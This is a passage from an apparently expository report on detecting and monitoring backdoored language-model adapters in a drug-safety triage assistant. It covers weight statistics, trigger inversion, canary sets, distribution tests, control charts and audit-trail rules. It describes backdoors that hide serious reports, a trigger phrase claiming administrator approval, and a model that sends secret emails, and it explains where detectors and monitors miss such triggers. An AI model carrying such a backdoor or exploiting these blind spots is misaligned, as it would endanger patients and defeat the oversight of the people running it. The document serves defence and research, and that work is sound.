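Lelle also tried to detect the poison from the weights. Lelle measured the overall size of the adapter's correction to each of the 196 matrices it corrects, adjusted each measurement for the size of the matrix, and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. On the model with 1.5 billion weights, this statistic alone separated the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. It also caught all six poisoned adapters that at least one of the two behavioural statistics had missed when the probes didn't overlap the trigger. The calculation took less than a second on an ordinary processor.

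It failed on the model with seven billion weights, where Lelle compared four clean adapters with 19 poisoned ones. The table gives the statistic in millionths.

| | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Range of clean adapters | 102.4 to 105.2 | 57.8 to 63.2 |
| Range of poisoned adapters | 106.2 to 111.9 | 57.3 to 64.2 |
| Average increase from poisoning | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
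| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On the larger model, poisoning changed the weights much less than the random numbers at the start of training did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on this model, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The best one detected nine of the 19 poisoned adapters without a false alarm.

Even on the small model, the limit worked only for adapters of rank 16. It would have passed every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. A company can read an adapter's rank from its settings file, but it needs a separate limit for each combination of rank and base model.

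The behavioural limits carried over better to other models. Without any adjustment, they gave the right result for all seven adapters that Lelle probed on the larger Qwen model and all four on a Llama model with one billion weights. Lelle concludes that behavioural testing is the method companies can use across models. This is probably right, but only two of the eleven adapters were clean, so there is very little evidence that the limits avoid false alarms on other models.

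The Llama result also depended on luck. The Llama model had learned to respond to the common word at the start of the trigger phrase, and many of Lelle's probes happened to begin with that word. The Qwen model had instead learned to respond to the name of the series of standards. The same poisoned data can therefore require different probes on different base models, and no one can yet predict which.

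The main weakness of probing is that it can miss a trigger worded unlike any of the probes. A second trigger, a phrase of ordinary English words that claimed an administrator's approval, worked 79% of the time on average. When no probe had similar wording, the three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean one had 0.029, so the gap did not separate poisoned adapters from the clean one. The mean attack rate did somewhat better, with two of the three poisoned adapters above the limit and the third right at it.

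The two weight studies also conflict on which statistics best reveal poisoning. Puertolas Merenciano's team found that the overall size of the correction was one of the two weakest indicators, with an average AUC of about 0.6, and that the concentration of the singular values was much better, at 0.75 to 0.83. Lelle found the opposite on the small Qwen model, where statistics based on size had AUCs of up to 1.00 and most of those based on concentration were close to chance.

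The choice of clean adapters may explain much of this. Lelle's were all trained on the same task with the same settings, so a 2% or 3% increase in size stood out. The other team's were trained on eight different datasets, so their sizes would have varied anyway. If this is the reason, size is a poor clue for a downloaded adapter, because the company doesn't know its training settings. It is more useful for a contractor's adapter if the company knows the settings and can train a few clean adapters for comparison.

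A much larger research programme supports Lelle's finding about model size. In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started a programme that funded several university and company teams to detect hidden backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best on small models when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison, and gets significantly worse on large, complex models. Trigger inversion, a search for the backdoor's trigger, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

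### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Trigger inversion searches for any input that changes the model's answers in many unrelated cases, instead of relying on the tester's list of phrases. There are too many possible inputs to try them all. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, three-token phrases, and trying each one at a rate of a million per second would take more than a century.

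Ordinary words with strong meanings also cause false alarms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *CSO-LLM* for language models that choose between fixed labels, as the triage assistant does when it rates a report. They poisoned 0.5% of the training data of a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They then ranked single tokens by how strongly each one pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top of the list consisted of words that naturally suggest praise, such as "effective", while the highest-ranked word from the real trigger came 830th. In the triage assistant, words such as "mild" or "recovered" would probably fill the top of the list for "not serious".

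Their remedy is to penalise words that act like ordinary evidence for the label. For each candidate z they compute

J(z) = M(z) + λC(z)

where M is low if the candidate pushes the model strongly towards the label. C is high if the candidate shifts the model's internal numbers in the same direction as a genuine change from a negative to a positive review. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the lowest J is the most suspicious. With λ at 50, "effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and the word from the trigger scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. This moved the trigger word from 830th place to second and "effective" from first to 2,354th.

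Microsoft's scanner narrows the search for triggers by getting the model to output text it has memorised. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that poisoned models reproduce their poisoned training examples more often and more exactly than their clean ones. The scanner prompts the model with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and generates text with 510 different settings. It then collects character strings that recur in these texts and cuts them into candidate triggers.

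The scanner scores each candidate by placing it before a few simple questions. Three signs count as suspicious: the model draws very little on the candidate when processing the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs greatly from the normal one. The scanner then tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

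The team tested 41 models with backdoors that always produced the same reply. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, and some of the backdoors were in adapters. The scanner found 36 of them (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models, although with so few clean models the actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%. It also found five of six backdoors that made a model write insecure code. Part of a trigger was enough to set off many of the backdoors, so the scanner often didn't need to reconstruct the trigger exactly.

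Two older scanners performed worse on these models than their developers had reported. One of them, ICLScan, detected 42% of the Llama-3.1-8B models poisoned to give a fixed reply, compared with 83% for the new scanner. Published detection rates often come from tests on the developers' own collections of models, so a company should expect lower rates on its own adapters.

A drug company would have to adapt the scanner before using it on a triage assistant. The scanner's last step needs a measure of harmful change, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one for fixed replies and another for insecure code. For triage, the measure could be the drop in the share of reports rated as serious. The scanner also needs the model's files, so it can't check models available only through a vendor's interface. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends treating the scanner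 as one part of a broader defence.

Triggers are harder to find when they are defined by meaning rather than fixed wording. Kaplan's adapter, for example, responds to confidential compound data, so there may be no recurring string to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internal numbers, already knowing what the backdoor does. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A company usually has even less information, since it doesn't know what the attacker wants.

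Other researchers aim for a hint instead of the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produces prompts related to the trigger. One of the test models stopped following its safety rules when lines from a Shakespeare play surrounded a request. The method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character, although none of the prompts it produced set off the backdoor. A reviewer who received a similar hint about a triage adapter, such as "reports from one clinic", would know which cases to test. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead presents a way to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

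These results are promising, but Reese and colleagues still consider backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, especially when the trigger is an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They say such triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete.

### False alarms when few adapters are poisoned

Poisoned adapters made up a large share, and often most, of the collections used to test the detectors above. The share is probably much lower in practice, which makes a flagged adapter less likely to be poisoned. Suppose a check finds every poisoned adapter and has a false positive rate of 2%. If it is run on 1,000 adapters, two of which are poisoned, it will flag both of those and about 20 of the 998 clean ones, so only about 9% of the flagged adapters will be poisoned.

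In general, if π is the share of poisoned adapters, R the recall and F the false positive rate, the probability that a flagged adapter is poisoned is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The perfect result on 50 clean adapters is still consistent with an F of 6%, which would produce about 60 false alarms and lower the probability to 3%. Better recall can't help much, because the example already assumes that the check misses nothing. The false positive rate matters far more, and it is the number these studies measure worst.

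A negative result is more reassuring, but mainly because poisoned adapters were already rare. With a recall of 85%, the probability that an adapter is poisoned falls from 0.2% before the check to 0.03% after it passes. There is still a 28% chance (1 − 0.85²) that at least one of the two poisoned adapters gets through.

A second check could remove most of the false alarms. If it also had a false positive rate of 2%, and its errors were independent of the first check's, an average of only 0.4 of the 20 clean adapters flagged by the first check would also fail the second. A weight check and a behavioural check are good candidates because they use different information. But an unusual task or poor training could make a clean adapter fail both, and Lelle's four clean adapters are too few to show how often that happens.

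The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a public site than for a drug company. A site that hosts 100,000 clean adapters would have to investigate 2,000 of them. A drug company that approves ten adapters a year would have one false alarm every five years, and could then train a replacement on data that its own staff have reviewed. That is little extra work when the adapter determines how quickly a physician sees a report. The company should therefore set its limits lower than a public site could, accepting a higher rate of false alarms to catch weaker backdoors.

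A flagged adapter may also have a real fault that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn shortcuts from their training data, such as linking cows with grassy backgrounds, and that attackers can exploit these in the same way as a deliberate backdoor. The deviation tool that rated one site's incidents too low had learned such a shortcut. A positive result therefore justifies holding back an adapter, but it is weak evidence that the supplier planted the fault.

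### A test that could settle the dispute

None of these studies directly compares the two approaches under the conditions that matter most to a drug company. A better test would use base models with at least seven billion weights, because Lelle's weight statistic stopped working at that size, and preferably also some with 70 billion. The triggers would include topics, such as a class of medicine or a type of patient, as well as fixed phrases. Some of the attackers would know exactly how the detectors work.

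The clean adapters should come from many developers and cover different tasks, including medical ones, as well as different ranks, training lengths and random starting values. To show with 95% confidence that its false positive rate is below 1%, a detector has to check 299 clean adapters without a false positive. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would do this just under 5% of the time (0.99^299). That is about six times as many clean adapters as Puertolas Merenciano's team used for each base model and 75 times as many as Lelle had for calibration.

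Developers would have to set each detector's thresholds before seeing any of the test adapters. The IARPA programme worked similarly, with test models hidden from the competing teams and a public leaderboard run by NIST. The organisers should report recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, as well as the AUC, because a company needs a threshold it can apply to a single adapter.

If weight checks still found most of the poisoned adapters, Lelle's failure at seven billion weights would look like a fault of the simple statistics used, not of weight checks in general. Companies could then screen every download in seconds. If only behavioural checks succeeded, companies would do better to spend their money on large sets of probes for each product and type of report. Given the results of Qin and colleagues, it seems quite possible that both kinds of check would fail on triggers based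 on meaning. In that case a company would have to rely on adapters it trains itself from data it has read.

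## The case for monitoring a model's behaviour in use

A backdoor that responds to a class of medicine or a type of patient may go undetected in every test before release, and the company will then sign the adapter that contains it. Supporters of monitoring accept this, but argue that a tampered triage assistant does its harm by rating reports wrongly, so the company should watch the ratings, regardless of what was changed or who changed it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) takes this position on language models that vendors run for their customers. It does not distinguish between a backdoor, a routine update and new hardware, because any lasting change in the answers can make an application less reliable.

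Monitoring has to cover what a system does as well as what it writes, because an adapter like Kaplan's can make a model send secret emails while its visible answers look normal.

Two clauses of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 support this view. Clause 10.3 says that companies should regularly monitor a model's performance to detect "any changes in the computerised system". Its example is an accidental change in lighting, but a swapped adapter is also a change in the system. Clause 10.4 says that companies should regularly check that the input data still fall within the range the model was built for, and define metrics for any drift.

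A company should monitor a model's performance on subgroups of its inputs as well as its overall accuracy. Clause 10.3 refers to performance "as defined by its metrics", so a company whose only metric is overall accuracy could comply by monitoring that alone. However, clause 3.2 tells companies to divide the inputs into subgroups where applicable, for example by site, equipment, product or severity of defect, and clause 4.2 allows different acceptance criteria for each. A company that tested its model this way can use the same subgroups for monitoring.

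### A canary set for a deterministic model

The simplest monitor is a canary set, which is a fixed set of a few hundred reports. At approval, the company runs these reports through the whole assistant on the production servers and stores each report's score, rating and the queue it went to. Every night, software runs the same reports again and compares the results with the stored ones.

A deterministic model, the only kind that draft Annex 22 allows in critical uses, gives the same output for the same input, so a difference of even one digit shows that something has changed. False alarms should be very rare as long as the hardware and software stay the same. The comparison should include scores as well as ratings, because retraining the weights could move a report's score from 0.9312 to 0.9287 and leave its rating at "serious".

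When a company sees only the ratings, for instance because a vendor runs the model, the choice of canaries matters a great deal. *VerIDeep* (2018) proposed computing inputs whose outputs react as strongly as possible to changes in the weights. *PublicCheck* (2022) used inputs close to the boundary between two labels. A small change to the weights may well switch the rating of a report that scores 0.501, but will almost never switch that of a report that scores 0.97. On a standard collection of small photographs, two inputs near the boundary detected 98% of the changes, compared with about 84% for two of the older kind and less than 10% for two random training images. With five inputs, the method caught every change in the tests.

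Even an exact comparison can miss tampering. If somebody rewrites one row of the embedding table, every canary that lacks the matching token still returns exactly the same score. A planted document has no effect on canaries that don't retrieve it. The canary set should therefore include at least one clearly serious report for every product. Probe phrases are also worth adding, although Lelle's results suggest that they work reliably only when their wording is close to the trigger's.

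Exact comparison fails when an unchanged model gives varying answers. Many language models choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, because a busy server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers, which changes the rounding. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that removes this effect by making the calculation independent of batch size. A company that runs its own assistant could use such software and keep the exact comparison. With a vendor's model, it usually has to compare distributions of answers.

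### Comparing two distributions of answers

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. The company runs each canary many times at approval and many times today. It then needs a measure of how far apart the two sets are, and a common one is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the squared form that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use, it is

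MMD = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(w, w′)] − 2E[k(z, w)]

where z and z′ are two random answers from approval, w and w′ are two from today, E is the average, and k is a score for how similar two answers are. If the model hasn't changed, answers from different dates resemble each other as much as answers from the same date, and the result is zero.

For a choice between fixed options, *AgentProv* (2026) sets k to 1 if two answers give the same option for the same question, and to 0 otherwise. This suits a seriousness rating. If the assistant rated a report "serious" in 90% of runs at approval and does so in 60% today, two runs from approval agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two runs from today agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

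Chance alone also produces differences, so the company needs to know how large a gap to expect from an unchanged model. Software can pool all the answers, shuffle them, split them into two random groups and measure the gap again, thousands of times. With 20 runs on each date, about 6% of shuffles give a gap at least as large as the one in the example, which is weak evidence that the model has changed. With 50 runs on each date, only about 0.1% of shuffles give a gap that large.

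Longer answers rarely match word for word, so Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same token. They gave models 25 passages from Wikipedia to continue and collected an average of ten answers to each. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median probability of 77.4% of detecting a range of changes, such as storing the weights with fewer digits or adding a hidden watermark to the text. It also detected a model they had trained further on computer code, even though the passages were unrelated to code. When they applied the test to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's own weights.

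Later work was less favourable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected reduced precision in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider, so the test would raise some false alarms.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, notes that honest providers choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and standing instructions, and that each choice shifts the answers. When the company set the alarm threshold high enough to tolerate these choices, an adapted maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test never detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. The company's own method runs each answer through a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely the answer is under that copy. After correcting for any shift that affects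 all the answers, it counts those that are still far too unlikely. It detected the 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings but missed it entirely in one, and it falsely flagged honest services at most 7% of the time.

Counting outliers also makes sense for detecting tampering, because a backdoor changes a few answers greatly and leaves the rest unchanged. But it can miss a false "not serious" from a triage model, because that is an ordinary answer for the model to give and its wording may be unremarkable.

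### Cheaper tests for hosted models

A test that takes hundreds of long answers is expensive to run every hour. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave a token, and it carries far more information than the token itself. The test averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares these averages between two dates:

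S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i on the two dates, and n is the number of tokens.

On 290 slightly altered versions of five models, this test had an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for the MMD test. Hourly monitoring at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year instead of $146. The team then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted four providers, but two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, so nobody outside these companies knows how many of the 37 were real.

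*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the boundary idea that works without log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned. The method uses short inputs for which the model returns two different first tokens about equally often at temperature zero. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Five such inputs, with three requests each, gave an AUC of 0.9 for about $2 a year. Over 23 days, eight of 53 services showed lasting changes. The provider's public changelog explained one of these changes. The provider had redirected the model's name to an entirely different model.

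In the 2025 tests, small changes made with adapters were the hardest for every method to detect, including log-probabilities. After 256 training steps, an adapter had changed the weights of one small model about 250 times less than full fine-tuning had. These results probably understate how well the methods would detect tampering, because the team trained its adapters at a rate far below the usual one and they had learned very little. An adapter that reliably hides liver failures would have to change the model more.

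### Control charts by product and site

The tests above use artificial inputs. A company can also monitor real inputs with a control chart, a tool that factories have used for decades. The chart plots a figure over time between two limits that mark its normal range, and the company investigates any value outside them. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to monitor medical AI with control charts.

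The triage assistant shows why one chart is not enough. Suppose the company receives 10,000 reports a month. Of these, 50 are about one product, and 15 of those 50 are serious. The assistant correctly classifies 95% of serious reports and 95% of non-serious ones. Somebody then swaps the adapter for one that rates every serious report on this product as non-serious.

| In one month | Before | After |
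|---|---|---|
| Serious reports on the product | 15 | 15 |
| Serious reports that the assistant rates as serious | about 14 | 0 |
| Sensitivity for the product | 95% | 0% |
| Accuracy over all 10,000 reports | 95.00% | 94.86% |
| Share of the product's 50 reports rated serious | 32% | 3.5% |

Overall accuracy falls by 0.005 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. Even if physicians re-rated all 10,000 reports, chance alone would typically move the monthly figure by about 0.2 points, so a chart of overall accuracy would not reveal the fall. Spot checks would hardly help either, because a random sample of 500 reports contains two or three on this product, and on average fewer than one of those is serious.

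A separate chart for the product reveals the change at once. The last row of the table is the best figure to plot because it needs no physician to re-rate anything. If p is the normal share of reports rated serious and n is the number of reports in the month, the usual limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.32 and n = 50, the limits are 12% and 52%. The tampered assistant's 3.5% is far below the lower limit, so the alarm goes off after the first full month. By then, all 15 of the month's serious reports on the product have gone to the routine queue.

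Plotting the figure every week wouldn't speed this up. With 12 or 13 reports per point, the lower limit falls below zero, so no result can cross it. At this share of serious reports, each point needs at least 20 reports, which takes four months for a product with five reports a month. Splitting the data by both product and site causes the same problem, so most companies would do better with one set of charts for products and another for sites.

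A weaker backdoor can stay inside the limits. If it hid only a third of the serious reports, the expected number rated serious would fall from 16 to about 11 a month, and the chart would signal in only about one month in 20. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small shortfalls instead of judging each month separately. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* cites earlier work that used such charts to follow the performance of medical AI. For this product, with x reports rated serious in month t, the sum could be

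Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + 16 − xₜ − 2.4)

The allowance of 2.4, half the drop the company wants to detect, keeps ordinary variation from building up. With an alarm threshold of 8, the chart would catch the weaker backdoor after about four months on average.

More charts also mean more false alarms. Even when nothing has changed, a figure falls outside the usual limits about 0.27% of the time. Monthly charts for 200 products would therefore produce six or seven false alarms a year, few enough for a safety department to investigate easily.

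### A fault that showed only in the trend

The deviation tool described in Bhandari's Pharmaceutical Online column is the best real example of what such charts can find. Each of its ratings looked plausible, and only the trend in ratings by site showed the fault.

Approving the ratings one at a time couldn't have revealed it, because each rating could look reasonable on its own. If 10% of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk, the probability of having none is about 35% in a run of ten, but about 1% in a run of 44.

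Monitoring the inputs under clause 10.4 could have caught the problem sooner. Software that compared each site's vocabulary with the training data would have detected within days that the packaging site used different words. Bhandari's client instead now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

The case also weakens the argument that human review makes monitoring unnecessary. Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a company that has tested a model less because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's consistency and keep records of the reviews. The company can plot those records on a separate chart. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides by staff as a warning sign. A site where staff never override the tool is also worth checking, because the reviewers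 may have stopped judging for themselves.

### Triggers too rare for spot checks

Charts find faults that affect many reports in one group. A trigger that appears in 1 of 2,000 reports, spread over all products, would affect about five reports a month and leave every chart within its limits. Random checks would have to find it instead. The probability that n checks include at least one report with the trigger is

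1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

For 500 checks this is 22%, and reaching 95% takes about 6,000 checks. At five minutes a report, those 6,000 checks would take a physician 500 hours.

Even then, the physician has encountered the trigger but not yet recognised it. An assistant with 95% accuracy makes about 300 ordinary mistakes in 6,000 reports. The trigger would add at most about three more, with nothing to distinguish them from the ordinary ones.

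Simple rules that run on every report are a better use of effort. EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, counts a reaction as serious if it results in death, is life-threatening, causes or prolongs a hospital stay, is disabling, is a congenital anomaly or is another medically important condition, according to *Seriousness and outcomes of reported adverse drug reactions*. If the person who sent the report ticked "results in death" and the assistant rated it as non-serious, software can send it to a physician without any information about triggers. This rule can't catch errors in reports that mention a hospital stay only in the free text, which are the reports for which a company most needs a language model.

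### Telling tampering from drift and vendor updates

An alarm shows that something has changed, usually for an innocent reason. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. A new laboratory instrument can cause dataset drift, and a new treatment guideline can cause concept drift. In pharmacovigilance, a news story about a mild rash could bring in hundreds of non-serious reports on one product. The share rated serious would then fall below the lower limit even though the assistant was working correctly.

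The company can tell most of these cases apart by taking reports on the product from before the alarm and running them through the current assistant. If a report that the assistant rated as serious in March is now rated non-serious, the system has changed. If the old reports keep their ratings, the new reports must be different. If the model's answers vary between runs, the company has to repeat each run and compare the distributions of ratings.

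| Replayed reports | Change records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same ratings | No change | The incoming reports have changed, by drift or through an attack on the inputs |
| Different ratings | An approved change on that date | The change had a side effect that testing missed |
| Different ratings | No change | Tampering, a fault, or an update that the vendor didn't announce |

The last row is hard to resolve when a vendor runs the model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names for two months and recorded the code OpenAI used to identify the configuration behind each answer. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes across 11,600 answers. The codes varied even for names that include a date, which customers take to mean a fixed version.

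The models' behaviour may have changed less often than the code, because the code also depends on servers and software. The log-probability test found no change in any of OpenAI's 19 services in 2025. The periods differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but together they suggest that an alarm on every new code would be useless, so customers need to test the models' answers instead.

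Faults can also resemble a partial attack. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers at first, and 16% in the worst hour, almost four weeks later. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. A company that sends all its canaries from one account could therefore keep reaching a right server while its safety staff reach a wrong one. The company should send canaries by the same routes as real reports and mix them with ordinary traffic.

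Sensitive tests make the sorting harder. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise about 18 false alarms a year if it runs daily on a model that never changes, and a very sensitive test will also react to a new graphics card. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) argues that sensitivity undermines this kind of integrity check altogether. That seems too strong for a company that controls its own servers, because it knows when it replaced a graphics card. The objection is more serious for customers of a vendor that doesn't announce changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that reduces the problem by combining evidence from repeated tests before it reports a change.

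### Who sets the baseline

All these methods compare the model with an earlier state that somebody has chosen as normal. If a contractor's adapter was already poisoned when it was approved, the fault is present in its canary answers and in the first month of every chart. The monitor would then treat the fault as normal and raise an alarm only when somebody repaired the model.

Draft Annex 22 covers only manufacturing, but its clause 4.3 suggests a baseline for monitoring. The clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to measure that process first. For the triage assistant, the baseline would be the ratings that physicians gave before the assistant was introduced. If they rated 30% of the product's reports as serious and the assistant rates only 3% that way, the chart shows the fault in its first month, even though nothing has changed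 since approval. Clause 4.2 makes an expert in the process responsible for the acceptance criteria, and the same person should set the limits on the charts. Whoever trained the adapter should not choose the canaries or approve their reference answers.

The baseline also needs protection after it is set. Some monitoring software recalculates the normal range from recent data, which avoids false alarms from slow drift. But a person who lowers the ratings a little each month could shift the normal range along with them. It is safer to keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after an approved change.

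Updating the model is also a risk, because the company has to record new answers for every canary and could accept a tampered answer among the legitimate ones. It should compare the old and new answers before accepting the new ones. If an update changes the ratings of nine canaries out of 300, a safety physician can read all nine reports in less than an hour and decide whether each new rating is right.

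## The case for access logs and audit trails

Inserting a tampered answer into a canary set requires an account with permission to edit the set, and swapping an adapter, rewriting a prompt or moving a cut-off also requires access. For this reason, manufacturing inspectors want a company to limit who can change a system, record each change and have an uninvolved colleague read the record. The colleague doesn't need to know what a backdoor looks like, because an adapter swap leaves the same log entry whether it ruins every rating or one in 100,000.

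The inspectors' experience comes from ordinary records, which people have long falsified. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists conduct the FDA had cited in warning letters since 2014. Staff had disabled audit trails, discarded test results and signed batch records for reviews they had not done.

### What the draft Annex 11 requires

In the 2011 version of Annex 11, which still applies, the European Commission only asks companies to consider an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. EMA's *Concept Paper on the revision of Annex 11* (2022) called for mandatory audit trails on critical systems where people can change data or settings by hand, and said any grace period had "long expired". The 2025 draft from PIC/S sets out this requirement in detailed clauses. The annex covers only manufacturing, so the examples in the table come from a vial-inspection line.

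| Clause | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 11.9 | A log of every login, with username, role, and login and logout times | Shows who was logged in when the reject cut-off moved |
| 11.10 | Segregation of duties: people who do GMP work have no administrator rights. Least privilege: nobody has more access than the job needs | An operator whose batch is failing can't relax the cut-off |
| 12.1 | An audit trail of all manual user interactions, including changes to settings and access rights | Records the new cut-off even though no inspection result changed |
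| 12.2 | Who made the change, the old and new values, the time, and the reason | "0.50 to 0.90, Tuesday 16:00, too many false rejects" |
| 12.3 | The trail is always on and no user can edit it. Only an administrator with no GMP duties may be able to switch it off, and doing so creates an entry | A gap in the record has a name attached |
| 12.6 | The reviewer is not directly involved in the work under review | The person who moved the cut-off doesn't check the entry |
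| 14.2 | Periodic reviews find undocumented changes, for example by configuration auditing | Reveals a weights file that somebody copied straight onto the disk |

Clause 14.2 is necessary because an audit trail does not record changes that bypass it. EMA's inspectors wanted reviewers to compare hardware and software baselines over time rather than start from the list of known changes. For a model, the signed list of digests can serve as the baseline.

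Regulators had not adopted the revision by late November 2026, although the concept paper had planned publication for June. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that by April the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text to go to the European Commission in the last quarter of the year. On 25 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *How Roche Is Building A Unified Data Governance Launchpad* described the revision as a work in progress, so the clauses may still change.

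Adopting some of those comments would weaken the draft as a defence against tampering. ISPE (2025), an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wants regulators to delete the clauses on access logs and independent review. It also wants to replace the whole section on periodic reviews with a short text that doesn't mention undocumented changes. More generally, it argues that the draft should state only the result to achieve, because the methods it prescribes will soon be out of date.

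ISPE's most important objection is that an audit trail is the history of a particular record, such as a test result, and that changes to settings and access rights belong in separate system logs. This distinction suits a laboratory database better than a model, because changing one cut-off in a model can alter thousands of later ratings without editing any existing record. Separate logs would be fine if companies protected them equally well and kept them as long as the ratings. But ISPE also argues that a log that isn't tied to a particular record can have no such retention requirement, so a company might delete the settings log years before anybody questions a rating.

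Requiring a reason for each change is more practical for adapters than for side-effect reports. Staff update the reports continually as new information arrives, and asking them to justify each correction would produce thousands of entries reading "new information". Adapter changes are rare and each one affects every later report, so recording the reason is useful and takes little effort.

### The US rule

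The American counterpart is 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records and signatures, which also applies outside manufacturing. Its main list of controls, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, applies where the people responsible for the records also control access to the system. They must limit access to authorised people, check each user's authority, and keep time-stamped audit trails of actions that create, modify or delete records. They must also keep each trail at least as long as the record it covers, and changes must not hide earlier entries.

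Unlike the European draft, this list doesn't require a reason for each change or an independent reviewer. It requires an audit trail of changes to the system's documentation, so a company could record every change to the user manual without recording any to the adapter. A company could bring the weights file under the main audit-trail requirement by treating it as an electronic record, but the rule doesn't mention models. The rule remains in force, although the FDA uses discretion in enforcing some audit-trail provisions, according to IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025).

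FDA guidance fills some of the gaps. Sidley's *US FDA Issues Final Guidance in Response to Continued Lapses* (2018) explains that where a manufacturing rule sets a time for reviewing data, such as before a batch is released, the company should review the audit trail just as often. For clinical trials, the FDA expects the audit trail to link each piece of data to its originator, according to Cooley's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems* (2024). DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, says the originator can be a person, a device or a system. If a model proposes a rating, the originator is a system, and only a digest can identify it exactly, because a name like "Triage assistant, version 3" could refer to two different sets of weights.

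### Events that a model's log needs

A company could comply fully with the draft Annex 11 and still miss most ways of altering a model. Clause 11.9 covers logins, and clause 12.1 covers manual interactions. Neither happens when a training program automatically installs a new adapter or a feed adds documents to the index. Such programs usually run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, so the log should also record who started the program or approved its schedule.

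For the triage assistant, each entry would give the account, the time, the reason and the change request, along with the details below.

| Event | Details to record |
|---|---|
| Change to weights, tokenizer or embedding table | Old and new digests |
| Adapter loaded, replaced or removed | Digests of the adapter, its settings and the base model; the server; the machine that sent the request |
| Prompt edited | Old and new text |
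| Cut-off or other setting changed | Old and new values |
| Index entry added, replaced or deleted | Digests of the document and its vector; the feed it came from |
| Training job | Digests of the dataset, the starting model and the resulting file; the training settings |
| Canary answer or chart limit replaced | Old and new values |
| Answer given | Report number, score, server, passages retrieved, and the digest of the full set of parts in use |

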